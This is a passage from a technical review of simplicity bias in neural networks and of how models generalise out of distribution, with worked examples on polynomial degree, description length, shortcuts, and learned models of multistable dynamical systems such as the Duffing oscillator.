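| Rule | Degree | Bits to list the inputs | Sum of squared coefficients | Output once one frozen input becomes −1 |
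|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the six inputs that varied | 6 | 10 | 1 | p |
| Multiply all ten inputs | 10 | 0 | 1 | −p |
| Give p if the four frozen inputs are all 1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/16 | 0 |

The first rule has the lowest degree possible for a consistent rule, and the third has the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients. The third rule is the average of 16 products, so each product has a coefficient of 1/16. It is also the smoothest of the three, because flipping one input usually leaves its output at 0. The second rule has the shortest description if the language has a short command for multiplying all the inputs, because the other two must also specify which inputs to treat differently, using one bit per input.

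"Choose the simplest consistent rule" therefore doesn't determine a prediction until someone chooses a measure of simplicity. Here, two of the three measures give opposite answers and the third gives none. Each measure also depends on a further choice. Description length depends on the language, just as sparsity depended on the choice of inputs in Aaronson and colleagues' version of the grue riddle. A norm depends on which numbers we square, and two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Other kinds of model have their own measures. For example, a dynamical system with one attractor (a set of states on which trajectories settle) is in one sense simpler than a system with several.

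### Training that selects the lowest degree

Chen and colleagues' very wide networks learned roughly the lowest-degree rule that fits the data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, show that several other kinds of network also tend to learn the lowest-degree rule. If the true rule is x₁·x₂ and x₂ is 1 throughout training, such a network learns x₁, which is wrong whenever x₂ is −1. They define "lowest degree" by comparing the sum of each rule's squared coefficients on the highest-degree terms, breaking ties with the next-highest degree, and so on, which leaves exactly one lowest rule among those that fit the training data.

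The reason is easiest to see in a very wide network whose hidden weights are random and fixed. If we write a hidden unit's output as a polynomial in the d inputs, a product of k inputs typically has a squared coefficient of about 1/d^k. To produce that product with a coefficient of 1, the network needs output weights whose squares add up to about d^k. With 100 inputs, that sum is about 100 for x₁ and 10,000 for x₁·x₂. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the training data, so it uses x₁. A small norm therefore leads to low degree when we compute the norm from this network's output weights, although it led to a different rule when we computed it from the coefficients in the table.

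Depth also changes the default. In the earlier example of a laboratory that ran every experiment at one pressure, a one-layer linear model that started from zero attributed half of a constant effect to pressure (in units where the pressure was 1). Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network attributes almost none of the effect to an input that never varies in training, provided its starting weights are small enough and meet a condition on their relative sizes. The last layer's constant term changes at full speed from the first step, while every other weight changes in proportion to the weights it is multiplied by, which start out tiny. By the time those weights have grown, the constant term already accounts for the effect.

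Experiments suggest that Transformers often learn the lowest-degree rule that fits the training data. In one experiment, the true rule was the product of two of 15 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and the training data never contained the case where both were −1. The Transformer learned x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct in the three cases it saw but gives −3 instead of 1 in the fourth. In another example, three people vote and the first two never both vote no in the training data. The lowest-degree rule that fits matches the majority in every case seen, but if the first two vote no and the third votes yes, it outputs yes when the majority is no.

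The lowest-degree rule that fits the training data can make very large errors on other inputs. Suppose the true rule is the product of all 15 inputs, and the training data include only cases with at most ten −1s. Abbe and colleagues prove that the lowest-degree rule then has an average squared error of more than a million, even though every correct answer is 1 or −1. They use this result to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. The ordinary multilayer network they trained on this task moved only partly toward the lowest-degree rule, putting more weight on low-degree terms as they lowered the limit on −1s.

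The preference for low degree has other exceptions. Multilayer networks often kept part of the higher-degree term, particularly at high learning rates. In one Transformer variant, the result depended on which input was frozen. Each position in this variant could use information only from earlier positions, and the network received no separate information about position. When the true rule was the product of the first two of 16 inputs, the network gave the product a weight of 0.55 if the first input was frozen and −0.02 if the second was, so in the second case it did not use the frozen input.

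The number of irrelevant inputs also mattered. When the true rule was the product of four inputs, one of them frozen, a Transformer with only those four inputs almost recovered the rule. With a few irrelevant inputs added, it learned the lowest-degree rule instead. The extra inputs therefore made the network's behaviour easier to predict but wrong, because it followed the known bias towards low-degree rules more closely.

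In one of their tests, a Transformer learned the lowest-degree rule that fit the training data, even though another rule that fit had a shorter description. Fifteen inputs sit in a circle, and the true rule adds up the products of every three neighbours. The first three inputs are never all −1 in training. The lowest-degree rule replaces one of the 15 products with seven lower-degree terms, so it takes more space to describe and doesn't treat every position alike. The Transformer's average squared error was 8.14. It fell to 0.95 when the researchers added a penalty for changing the output when the inputs are reordered, even though most reorderings do change the true rule's output. They suggest that symmetry or description length may be a better guide than degree for reasoning tasks.

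### When the lowest-degree rule is right

The same preference gives correct answers when the inputs don't interact. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model (which generates images by removing noise step by step) on small pictures of circles. Each picture had a light or dark background and a large or small circle in red or blue. The training set contained four of the eight possible combinations, a base combination and the three that differed from it in one attribute. The model then generated good images of the other four.

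These data determine the effect of changing each attribute alone, but not the effect of changing two together. If we write 0 for an attribute's base value and 1 for its changed value, the product of any two attributes is 0 throughout training, so the data do not constrain its coefficient. The lowest-degree rule sets this coefficient to 0, which is correct here because changing a circle's size does not affect its colour. If a designer had wanted circles with two changed attributes to become squares, the same training set would have led to the wrong pictures.

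Ge and colleagues attribute the success to simplicity, which they measure as the sum of the squared weights and biases. Their evidence comes from a much smaller network that receives the three attributes as numbers and has to copy them. After training on the four combinations, it also copied the others correctly. They then trained about 110 networks to copy the training combinations but give altered outputs on the rest. These networks had larger weights than the one that generalised. The researchers did not make this comparison for the diffusion model.

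They also prove guarantees for a learner that minimises its training loss plus a penalty for complexity. If every rival rule is more complex than the true one by at least a fixed amount, the excess error on shifted data falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Without that gap, the error falls more slowly, provided that rivals nearly as simple as the true rule make nearly the same predictions. Both results assume that the true rule is the simplest one that fits the training distribution. For a learner that penalises degree, this assumption fails when the true rule is x₁·x₂ and x₂ is constant in training.

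### Do simpler networks do better under shift?

In most real tasks nobody knows the true rule, so researchers measure the simplicity of trained networks and check whether the simpler ones perform better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, use a form of polynomial degree. A polynomial in thousands of pixels would have far too many terms to fit, so they choose two training images, blend one gradually into the other, and record how the network's output changes along the way. They fit this one-dimensional curve with a sum of standard polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The effective degree is

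ED = Σ k·|c_k|

averaged over many pairs of images. A network whose output changes in a straight line between images has a low effective degree, and one whose output wiggles has a high one.

In a check, polynomial rules of degree 1, 2 and 5 had effective degrees of 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92. But doubling the outputs of the degree-1 rule raised its effective degree to 1.34, above the degree-2 rule's. A second version of the measure divides by the total size of the coefficients, which removes nearly all of this dependence on scale.

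For image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings, effective degree correlated strongly (0.94) with the gap between training and test accuracy, but the test images came from the same source as the training images. The evidence about shift comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues used effective degree as a penalty while fine-tuning two versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images, on ImageNet photographs. The penalty raised average accuracy on five shifted datasets, including sketches and ObjectNet, from 44.0% to 45.3% for one version and from 53.7% to 55.3% for the other. The second version also gained 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, about half its gain under shift.

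Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measure smoothness differently, by dividing a network's sensitivity to low frequencies in an image (gradual changes across the picture) by its sensitivity to high frequencies (fine detail). A network with a higher ratio counts as simpler. To vary the ratio, they replace the sharp corner in each ReLU unit with a smoother curve before fine-tuning CLIP. The table gives their results for one network, where a setting of 1.0 means an ordinary ReLU. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets for CIFAR-10, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

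| Smoothness setting | Sensitivity ratio | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | CIFAR-10.2 accuracy | iWildCam score under shift | CIFAR-10 accuracy under a strong adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2% | 86.0% | 27.4 | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 90.9% | 86.0% | 27.0 | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.4% | 87.7% | 28.0 | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3% | 87.2% | not reported | 26.6% |

Networks with smoother units scored one or two points higher on the new CIFAR test sets but about 15 points lower under attack. On iWildCam there was no clear trend. Chang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 4.8% for this network at a setting of 0.9, but that figure averages ordinary and shifted test data, and the score on shifted data fell slightly. A larger network of the same type improved on shifted data at that setting, from 27.5 to 30.9, but lost most of the gain at 0.8. For a Transformer,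 whose simplicity they varied in another way, the score on shifted data rose from 24.7 to 26.6 whether they made the network simpler or more complex.

The choice of measure also affects whether networks appear to differ. An older measure, based on how much the output varies as one image blends into another, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 across all these settings. On this evidence, making image classifiers simpler tends to help a little under natural shifts, up to a point that depends on the task and the network, but often makes adversarial attacks more effective.

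Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which their penalty fails. They joined each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched it, so a network could use either half. Accuracy was about 99.9% with or without the penalty. It fell to 48% when they scrambled the digits and did not change when they scrambled the photographs, so both networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle.

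### What a shortcut costs

The digit in that example is a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will rely on one. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. We first send a rule, then whatever extra information they need to correct its mistakes. If the rule gives the right label a probability of q, that label costs −log₂ q bits. The total for N examples is

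total bits = bits for the rule + N × average bits per label

and the best rule is the one with the smallest total. The first part is a fixed cost and the second grows with the data, so the best rule can change as N grows.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, while the true rule takes 300 bits and is never wrong. If we encode labels with the shortcut, we give its answer a probability of 95%. Each label then takes 0.074 bits when the shortcut is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, or 0.286 bits on average. The true rule takes 280 more bits to describe but uses 0.286 fewer bits per example, so its total description becomes shorter after 280/0.286 ≈ 980 examples.

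| Shortcut's error rate in training | Extra bits per label | True rule becomes cheaper after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.722 | 390 examples |
| 5% | 0.286 | 980 examples |
| 1% | 0.081 | 3,470 examples |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 24,500 examples |
| 0% | 0 | never |

The last row covers the joined digits and vehicles, as well as x₁ when x₂ is frozen. No amount of data from the same source will make simplicity favour the true rule, but a few examples from a different source can. If 1% of the training set comes from a source where the shortcut always fails, the 1% row applies.

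More data can also lead a learner to the wrong rule. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the robust rule we want is wrong on 15% of examples, and encoding the labels with it takes 0.61 bits each. Suppose also that a far more complicated rule can predict every label by exploiting quirks of the training sources, but takes 5,000 more bits to describe. After about 8,200 examples, the complicated rule would give the shorter total encoding, and a learner that minimises total bits would abandon the robust rule for one that may fail on new sources. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a window of dataset sizes, large enough to rule out simple shortcuts but too small to justify complicated ones, in which networks learn the robust rule.

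Two experiments tested this by training networks to say whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first, the digit always determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger. In the second, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit. The colour code was reversed in half of the images, and a pattern along one edge showed which code applied. A network had to memorise 100 versions of this pattern to use it. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and networks trained on larger datasets relied on the pattern instead.

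To find out which feature a network used, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Across all their variations of the task, the dataset size at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted size at 0.976. The networks switched gradually because they can use two features at once, whereas the calculation assumes that they use only one.

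Nobody can compute the true description length of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly a network learned each feature when that feature was the only useful one. "Simple" here therefore means easy for that kind of network to learn. The experiments show that learning curves for separate features predict which feature a network relies on when several are useful, at least for small networks and toy images. They are weaker evidence that networks favour short descriptions more generally. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pre-training on varied data should make complicated but robust rules easier to learn, because the network has already learned part of what they require.

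### Representations that discard too much

A network can also be too simple in how it represents its inputs. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) studies the list of numbers that an image network produces just before its final decision. Each image's list can be treated as a point, so the images of each class form a cloud of points. The paper measures each cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. It also measures each cloud's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among clouds of the same dimension and size, those with higher utility are easier to separate.

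Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10, then trained only a new final layer to test how well the same representations could distinguish classes the networks had never seen. Networks with almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed markedly on the new classes. Those with lower effective dimension tended to do worse, as did those with lower utility. They then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but where the older set had higher effective dimension and utility, it did better on new datasets.

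Their formula for how easily the classes can be separated helps to explain the result for dimension. All else being equal, flatter clouds are easier to separate, so training favours compressing them. But a network that discards everything irrelevant to telling cats from dogs may have discarded information required to tell oaks from birches. This kind of transfer differs from the shifts in the rest of this section because it changes the question as well as the inputs. When the question is fixed, discarding irrelevant directions protects a sparse rule. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the best amount of compression depends on what the network will be used for later.

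### Why should simplicity track truth?

If some measures of simplicity lead to the right rule and others to the wrong one, we need a reason to expect a particular measure to succeed. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the usual explanation of why networks generalise lacks such a reason. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

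Classical learning theory justifies a version of the preference for simplicity. If a class of rules has a small VC-dimension, then with enough examples a rule's error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data from the same source, whether or not the world is simple. This guarantee depends on the VC-dimension of the class, not the simplicity of each rule, so it applies even to a class of ten extremely complicated rules.

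Large networks don't satisfy the theorem's condition. They can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so the class of rules they can learn is not small in the relevant sense. Many theorists therefore explain the networks' success by arguing that training selects a simple rule from those that fit, and that simple rules generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training has such preferences but object to the claim that simple rules generalise well. They know of no theorem that links an individual rule's simplicity to its accuracy as the classical theorem does for classes. Some published guarantees come close, but they give useful numbers only if the rules that fit real data are simple in the chosen language, which is the assumption in question. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling a small norm "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look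 like an application of a familiar principle.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three replies, one of which is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen, for example, proposes treating "simpler propositions are more likely to be laws" as a basic principle of reasoning that needs no further justification. Lin and colleagues' argument from physics supports a similar view. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption too strong when stated this generally. They add that we can't cite the success of machine learning as evidence for a simple world and then use the simple world to explain that success. The example with ten inputs shows a further problem, since assuming a simple world could lead to any of three incompatible predictions, depending on how we measure simplicity.

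A second reply is that the people who make datasets may leave simple patterns for a network to find when they decide what to record, standardise it and sort it into categories. That could explain good results on curated test sets, but it gives less reason for confidence when nobody has curated the inputs. It also applies poorly to internet text, which people collect with little sorting.

The third reply is to look for reasons within each field instead of a general principle. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* does this for photographs, whose statistics have a particular structure that networks are well suited to exploit. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a retreat from the generality of the classical theory, though they don't endorse any of the three replies. The third fits the experimental evidence best, because the most useful amount of smoothness differed between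 CIFAR-10 and the wildlife photographs, and low degree was right for coloured circles but wrong for votes.

Their argument concerns new data from the same source. A distribution shift widens the gap, because the classical theorem may no longer apply either. The theorem for sparse rules fills part of the gap by showing that only some shifts can do harm, though it doesn't show that sparse rules are more likely to be true. Low degree doesn't limit the harmful shifts in this way, since the sum of a thousand inputs has degree 1 and changes whenever any one of them does.

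## Can a model trained in one part of a dynamical system predict the rest?

A model of a dynamical system learns a rule that predicts the next state from the current one, and it makes long forecasts by applying that rule repeatedly to its own output. Starting it from a state unlike those in its training data gives it OOD inputs. This is covariate shift, because the same equations hold in every state. When researchers simulate the system, they can compare the learned rule with the true one in any state.

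Many of the experiments use the Duffing oscillator:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x − 0.1x³ − 0.5y

We can picture this as a ball rolling along a track with two dips and a hump between them. Its position is x, its velocity is y, and the last term is friction. The state space, the set of all possible states, is the plane of positions and velocities. The ball can rest in the dip at x = −3.16 or the one at x = 3.16. It can also balance on the hump at x = 0, but the slightest push dislodges it. The resting states in the dips are attractors, and the basin of each is the set of starting states from which the ball ends up there. Systems with more than one attractor are multistable.

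Where a ball settles depends on its velocity as well as its position, so the basins aren't simply the left and right halves of the plane. A ball released at rest at x = 1 rolls into the right-hand dip, but a ball that passes x = 1 moving left at speed 2 crosses the hump and settles on the left. Far from the dips, the basins form interleaved bands, because a fast ball crosses the hump several times before friction traps it.

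No trajectory leaves its basin, so data from one basin contain no state from the other. The theorem for sparse rules doesn't help here because the true rule uses both x and y, and no pair of x and y values occurs in both basins.

### Scoring a model on the whole state space

In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) ask when a model trained in some basins can recover the others. They argue that the usual score, the squared error between predicted and true trajectories, is a poor test. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. In the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, a difference of one millionth grows to about 1 within roughly 15 time units, so even a perfect model soon has a large squared error if its starting state is slightly off. Squared error also doesn't measure long-run properties such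 as the shape of an attractor, and it may not show that a model lacks one of the attractors.

They define two other errors. The statistical error compares how much time the true and learned systems spend in each part of the state space. For each starting state, it is the smallest average distance we would have to move the points of one trajectory to match the distribution of points in the other. To make this easy to compute, they project both trajectories onto random directions and average the distances along those directions. They then average over a grid of starting states.

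The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends up in the wrong place or with the wrong kind of motion. A prediction counts as correct only if the true and learned trajectories settle on sets that lie close together. Their Lyapunov exponents, the long-run rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge, must also have the same signs, and the largest exponents must agree to within 25%.

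Suppose a model of the Duffing oscillator sends every ball to the left-hand dip. In any region that is symmetric about the resting state at the top of the hump, half of the starting states belong to the right-hand basin, so the topological error is 0.5. Each ball that starts in that basin ends up 6.32 from where it should, a distance that averages about 4.0 when measured along random directions. Half the balls are misplaced, so the statistical error over a long run is about 2.0. Göring and colleagues prove that when a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin.

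### With the right library, one trajectory can be enough

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) fits equations to data using a function library, a list of candidate terms chosen in advance. For the Duffing oscillator, the library might contain all ten products of x and y up to degree three, including the constant. SINDy estimates the rates of change of x and y from successive measurements and fits each rate with a weighted sum of the library terms. A common version then deletes terms with small weights, refits the rest, and repeats. If this works, one term remains in the first Duffing equation and three remain in the second.

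Göring and colleagues prove that a single trajectory determines the system everywhere if the library contains all the right terms and the trajectory meets one condition. The condition is that a weighted sum of library terms can be zero at every state the trajectory visits only if all its weights are zero. If two rules built from the library both fit the trajectory, their difference is a weighted sum of library terms that is zero at every visited state, so all its weights are zero. The two rules are therefore identical and agree in every basin. This is the earlier argument about free weights in a linear rule, with library terms in place of inputs, and it does not depend on sparsity.

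A circular orbit violates the condition. The equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x describe a frictionless spring, and one of its orbits is the circle x² + y² = 1. Since x² + y² − 1 is zero along this orbit, we can add any multiple of it to either equation without changing the fit. If the library contains all terms up to degree three, we can also multiply x² + y² − 1 by x or by y, so each equation has three free combinations of weights. Göring and colleagues give a practical check for such combinations that uses only the data and the library. They also tested SINDy on a system with two closed orbits. It recovered the whole system from the inner orbit, which meets the condition, but not from the outer one, which doesn't.

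Their theorem allows a user to remove terms until the solution is unique, but this helps only if the true terms remain. A larger library is more likely to include the true terms, but its solution may not be unique. Without friction, the Duffing ball's energy, y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40, would stay constant along each trajectory. One moving trajectory could still determine the equations with a library of terms up to degree three, but not with one up to degree four, which contains every term in the energy. The difference between the energy and its constant value is zero along the trajectory, so we could add any multiple of it to either equation without changing the fit.

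### When the library is wrong

A model of the Duffing oscillator can be correct only locally if the library lacks the cubic term. Near the right-hand dip, the closest quadratic approximation to x − 0.1x³ is −0.95x² + 4x − 3.16. This is correctly zero at x = 3.16, but its only other zero is at x = 1.05. The approximate system therefore has its hump in the wrong place and no left-hand dip, so a ball at rest just left of 1.05 accelerates leftwards without limit. In Göring and colleagues' experiment, SINDy recovered both basins when its library included the cubic term, but without that term the equations it found were at best locally correct.

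Smaller errors can matter too. *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing* (Zhang and Cornelius, 2022) studied an iron pendulum bob hanging above three magnets. Friction eventually brings the bob to rest over one of them, but their basins are so finely intermingled that a tiny shift in the starting position can change which one. The models used next-generation reservoir computing, which predicts the next state by adding a weighted sum of library terms to the current one. The table shows how often they predicted the right magnet.

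| Function library | Correct magnet |
|---|---|
| Exact magnetic forces, short time steps | 98.6% |
| Exact magnetic forces, trained on one trajectory | 85.0% |
| Exact form of the forces, magnets misplaced by about 1% of their spacing | below 50% |
| 1,000 bell-shaped functions similar to the forces | 53.4% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

The model trained on one trajectory had seen only one basin, yet its accuracy rose to over 98% with shorter time steps. Zhang and Cornelius compare this result with an earlier one by Gauthier and colleagues, who recovered the basins of three coexisting attractors from a single trajectory of another system. That system's equations are quadratic, so an ordinary polynomial library contained their exact terms.

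Both the bell-shaped functions and polynomials fitted the training data almost perfectly, but most trajectories of the polynomial models ran off to infinity. A model that fits well predicts the next step accurately from the true state, but in a long forecast it starts each step from its own previous prediction, so small errors can accumulate until the predicted bob goes to the wrong magnet. Some forecasts ended at the wrong magnet even from starting points in the training set.

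The pendulum is an unusually hard test. When Zhang and Cornelius raised the bob, which made the basins simpler, the bell-shaped functions did much better. For the Duffing oscillator, a small error in the coefficients mainly shifts the boundary between the basins, so it affects only starting states near that boundary.

### Without a library, infinitely many models fit

Göring and colleagues' second theorem covers all rules whose outputs and rates of change vary continuously with the state. Even with perfect knowledge of one basin, infinitely many of these rules are consistent with that knowledge but fail in another basin.

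They construct these rules by altering the true one inside a small patch of the unseen basin. A smooth "bump" function Λ equals 1 in the middle of the patch and falls to 0 at its edge. If f is the true rule and s is a rule that pulls every nearby state towards a chosen resting point, the altered rule is

g = f + Λ · (s − f)

Outside the patch, g equals f, so g fits every trajectory in the training basin. In the middle of the patch, g equals s and creates a false attractor. Each choice of resting point gives a different rule consistent with the training trajectories. Such a rule is a smooth version of the "animal XOR pixel colour" rule.

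The theorem shows that bad rules exist, but not that training produces them. A model with a tiny false attractor would also be good enough for most purposes, since its error could be very small. Experiments are needed to test whether real training methods produce serious errors.

### What trained models do in the unseen basin

Göring and colleagues tested three common kinds of model on the Duffing oscillator: recurrent neural networks, which compute each state from the previous one; neural ODEs, which are networks that output rates of change; and reservoir computers, which pass the data through a network with fixed random connections and train only a weighted sum of that network's activity. They trained each kind 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced those trajectories well, but all three kinds failed to generalise to the other basin. Often a model predicted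 that a ball from the unseen basin would end up at the attractor the model had learned.

The models could represent both attractors. When Göring and colleagues trained them on data from both basins, all three kinds reproduced both, with statistical errors below 0.003. For the recurrent network, the error over the whole state space stayed high however many trajectories they added from a single basin, but a few from the second basin quickly reduced it. They got similar results on a three-variable system with two chaotic attractors. SINDy, given a library with the correct quadratic terms, recovered both attractors of that system from one trajectory.

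In another experiment, they took 20 recurrent networks that already handled both Duffing basins and retrained each network 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about 20-fold. The same kind of forgetting occurred in the system with two chaotic attractors and in a six-variable model of the atmosphere.

A linear model would not have forgotten, because gradient descent never changes weight combinations that the data don't constrain. In a nonlinear network, the loss can be flat in one direction at first but slope farther along it, so unconstrained combinations may still change. Göring and colleagues measured how the training loss curved around the networks that handled both basins. When they computed the loss on both basins, it curved upwards in about 172 directions and was flat in 182. On one basin alone, it curved upwards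 in only 103 and was flat in 311. Removing the second basin therefore removed many of the constraints on the parameters.

### Why training favours a single attractor

Göring and colleagues identify two biases that may also work against learning a second attractor. The first is present before training starts. They gave recurrent networks random weights, ran them from many starting states, and recorded where the trajectories settled. With the small starting weights researchers normally use, every network had a single resting point. Larger weights produced more complicated behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train.

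This is a simplicity bias towards systems with one attractor. It is harmless when the true system has only one, but it gives the wrong answer for the Duffing oscillator, which has two. The bias can't be the whole explanation, since networks that start with one attractor do learn two when the data include both. Göring and colleagues consider the training process more important than the starting weights.

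The second bias is towards wide minima. Networks trained on both basins had narrower minima, on average, than networks trained on only one. Width was measured by how far the parameters could move in random directions before the loss on a trajectory in both training sets rose by 5%. Gradient descent with random batches of data tends to find wide minima, which may make it less likely to find solutions that generalise.

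However, width is an uncertain measure. In these recurrent networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by the same constant can change the measured width without changing any prediction. The finding is also the opposite of the usual one in deep learning, where wider minima tend to generalise better.

### Two variables are enough

The Duffing models failed with only two state variables, so this kind of failure doesn't require high input dimension. Position and velocity both vary in the training data, so no direction is frozen. The input and intrinsic dimensions are both 2, and d − r gives zero free weights for a linear rule. A flexible rule is still undetermined because the data miss a region of the plane, and d − r does not detect missing regions.

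High dimension alone doesn't cause failure either. Zhang and Cornelius modelled a ring of 83 oscillators, each influencing only its two neighbours. Using the exact interaction terms, their model predicted the right attractor for 97.5% of starting states on a random two-dimensional slice of the 83-dimensional state space. On a ring of only nine oscillators, models using polynomials or general sines and cosines did about as well as random guessing. They trained these models on 1,000 trajectories, so the results don't test prediction in unseen basins, but they show that the right terms can matter more than the number of variables. The exact terms also gave the model much of the answer, because they included only the pairs of oscillators that interact.

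### A reservoir computer that found the second attractor

The strongest evidence against a general failure comes from *Learning Beyond Experience*, in which Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) trained a reservoir computer with only 75 nodes on ten Duffing trajectories, all from the left-hand basin. The model correctly predicted the existence and location of a second resting state. In one test with 36 new starting states from both basins, it predicted the wrong resting state for only one. It also predicted most of both basins correctly when given only position, without velocity.

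This result is compatible with the theorem about unrestricted rules, because a training method can have an inductive bias that happens to select a good rule. Norton and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from their method of fitting the output weights, which favours small weights, but they didn't test this explanation.

The model's performance depended on the range of its training data. Norton and colleagues chose starting positions and velocities at random from a square centred on the hump, keeping only those in the left-hand basin. When the square ran from −10 to 10, the model did well. At ±6 it still predicted the second attractor, but made mistakes in the outer parts of the test region. At ±4 it missed the attractor at x = 3.16 and predicted a false one near x = 1.11. Once the range reached about ±7, models trained on one basin did as well as models trained on both. Both kinds did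 worse on starting states far outside their training range.

The shape of the basins helps to explain this. A ball that eventually settles on the left may first pass through the right-hand dip at high speed. Such trajectories never enter the other basin, but they run through the bands on either side of it, so they show how the ball accelerates on both sides of the hump. To infer the second dip, the model has to extrapolate from the behaviour of fast balls there to that of slow ones. For this system, distance from the training data seems to matter more than which basin a state belongs to.

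Göring and colleagues' reservoir computer failed on the same equations, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Göring and colleagues | Norton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 500 | 75 |
| Training trajectories | 4 | 10 |
| Length of each trajectory | 40 time units | 5 time units |
| Penalty on large output weights | none | small |
| True states supplied before each forecast | 1 | 10 |
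| Area of the test region | 40 | 400 |

Near a resting state, the Duffing ball's oscillations shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every four time units. The ball is therefore practically at rest for most of a 40-unit trajectory, and much of Göring and colleagues' data contained little information about fast motion. If their training trajectories also started within their smaller test region, they resembled the ±4 case in which Norton and colleagues' model also failed. Nobody has yet varied these settings one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them caused the different results.

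Norton and colleagues also tried the magnetic pendulum, training a model with 2,500 nodes on 100 trajectories from one basin. The model predicted the right magnet in 67% of cases, compared with 47% for choosing the magnet nearest to the bob when the forecast began. It captured the overall pattern of all three basins, but near one of the unseen magnets it predicted that the bob would circle endlessly in a small loop instead of coming to rest. To start each forecast, it needed the first two time units of the true trajectory. Zhang and Cornelius had found that a smaller reservoir computer, trained on a single trajectory, needed about six time units of that same trajectory to reproduce the rest, and by then it was almost settled which magnet the bob would end at.

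A model can also reproduce an attractor well and still be wrong about the states around it. In *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026) used a chaotic system that has no resting states. Some of their reservoir computers closely matched its motion but had resting states of their own. In the case they examined, adding training trajectories that had not yet reached the attractor moved the false resting state without removing it. The researchers removed such states by changing one of the reservoir's equations so that no resting state was possible, whatever the trained weights.

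Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, also build an assumption into the model. The form of their neural ODE makes every trajectory settle and allows several attractors, and the model captured multiple basins in their benchmarks. This form removes the bias towards a single attractor, but a model still needs more data or assumptions to locate an attractor missing from its training data.

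### Models trained on many systems

A model might also get its inductive bias from training on other systems. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) trained a model called DynaMix on simulations of 34 systems. Given a short recording of a new system, DynaMix predicts what comes next without further training (zero-shot forecasting). Across 54 test systems, it reproduced long-run behaviour better than several larger models built for general time series.

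Some of those larger models appeared to succeed by copying. On the chaotic Lorenz system, one called Chronos repeated the pattern in the recording it was given. Its forecast had a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.02, which indicates nearly periodic motion. The true value is about 0.87, and DynaMix's forecast had an exponent of 0.96.

Hemmer and Durstewitz also started DynaMix from states outside the range of the recording. In a two-variable system whose trajectories settle into a repeating cycle, it correctly predicted that these new trajectories would join the cycle. DynaMix generalised to new states here, but the recording already showed the cycle. Finding the Duffing oscillator's second dip from a recording of only the first would be a harder test.

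Later work suggests that this kind of forecasting requires little stored knowledge about other systems. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reduces DynaMix to two parameters, and the reduced model remains highly competitive on chaotic, cyclic and real-world systems. Two parameters can't store much about 34 systems, so nearly all the information in the model's forecasts must come from the recording. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict an attractor that the recording never approaches.

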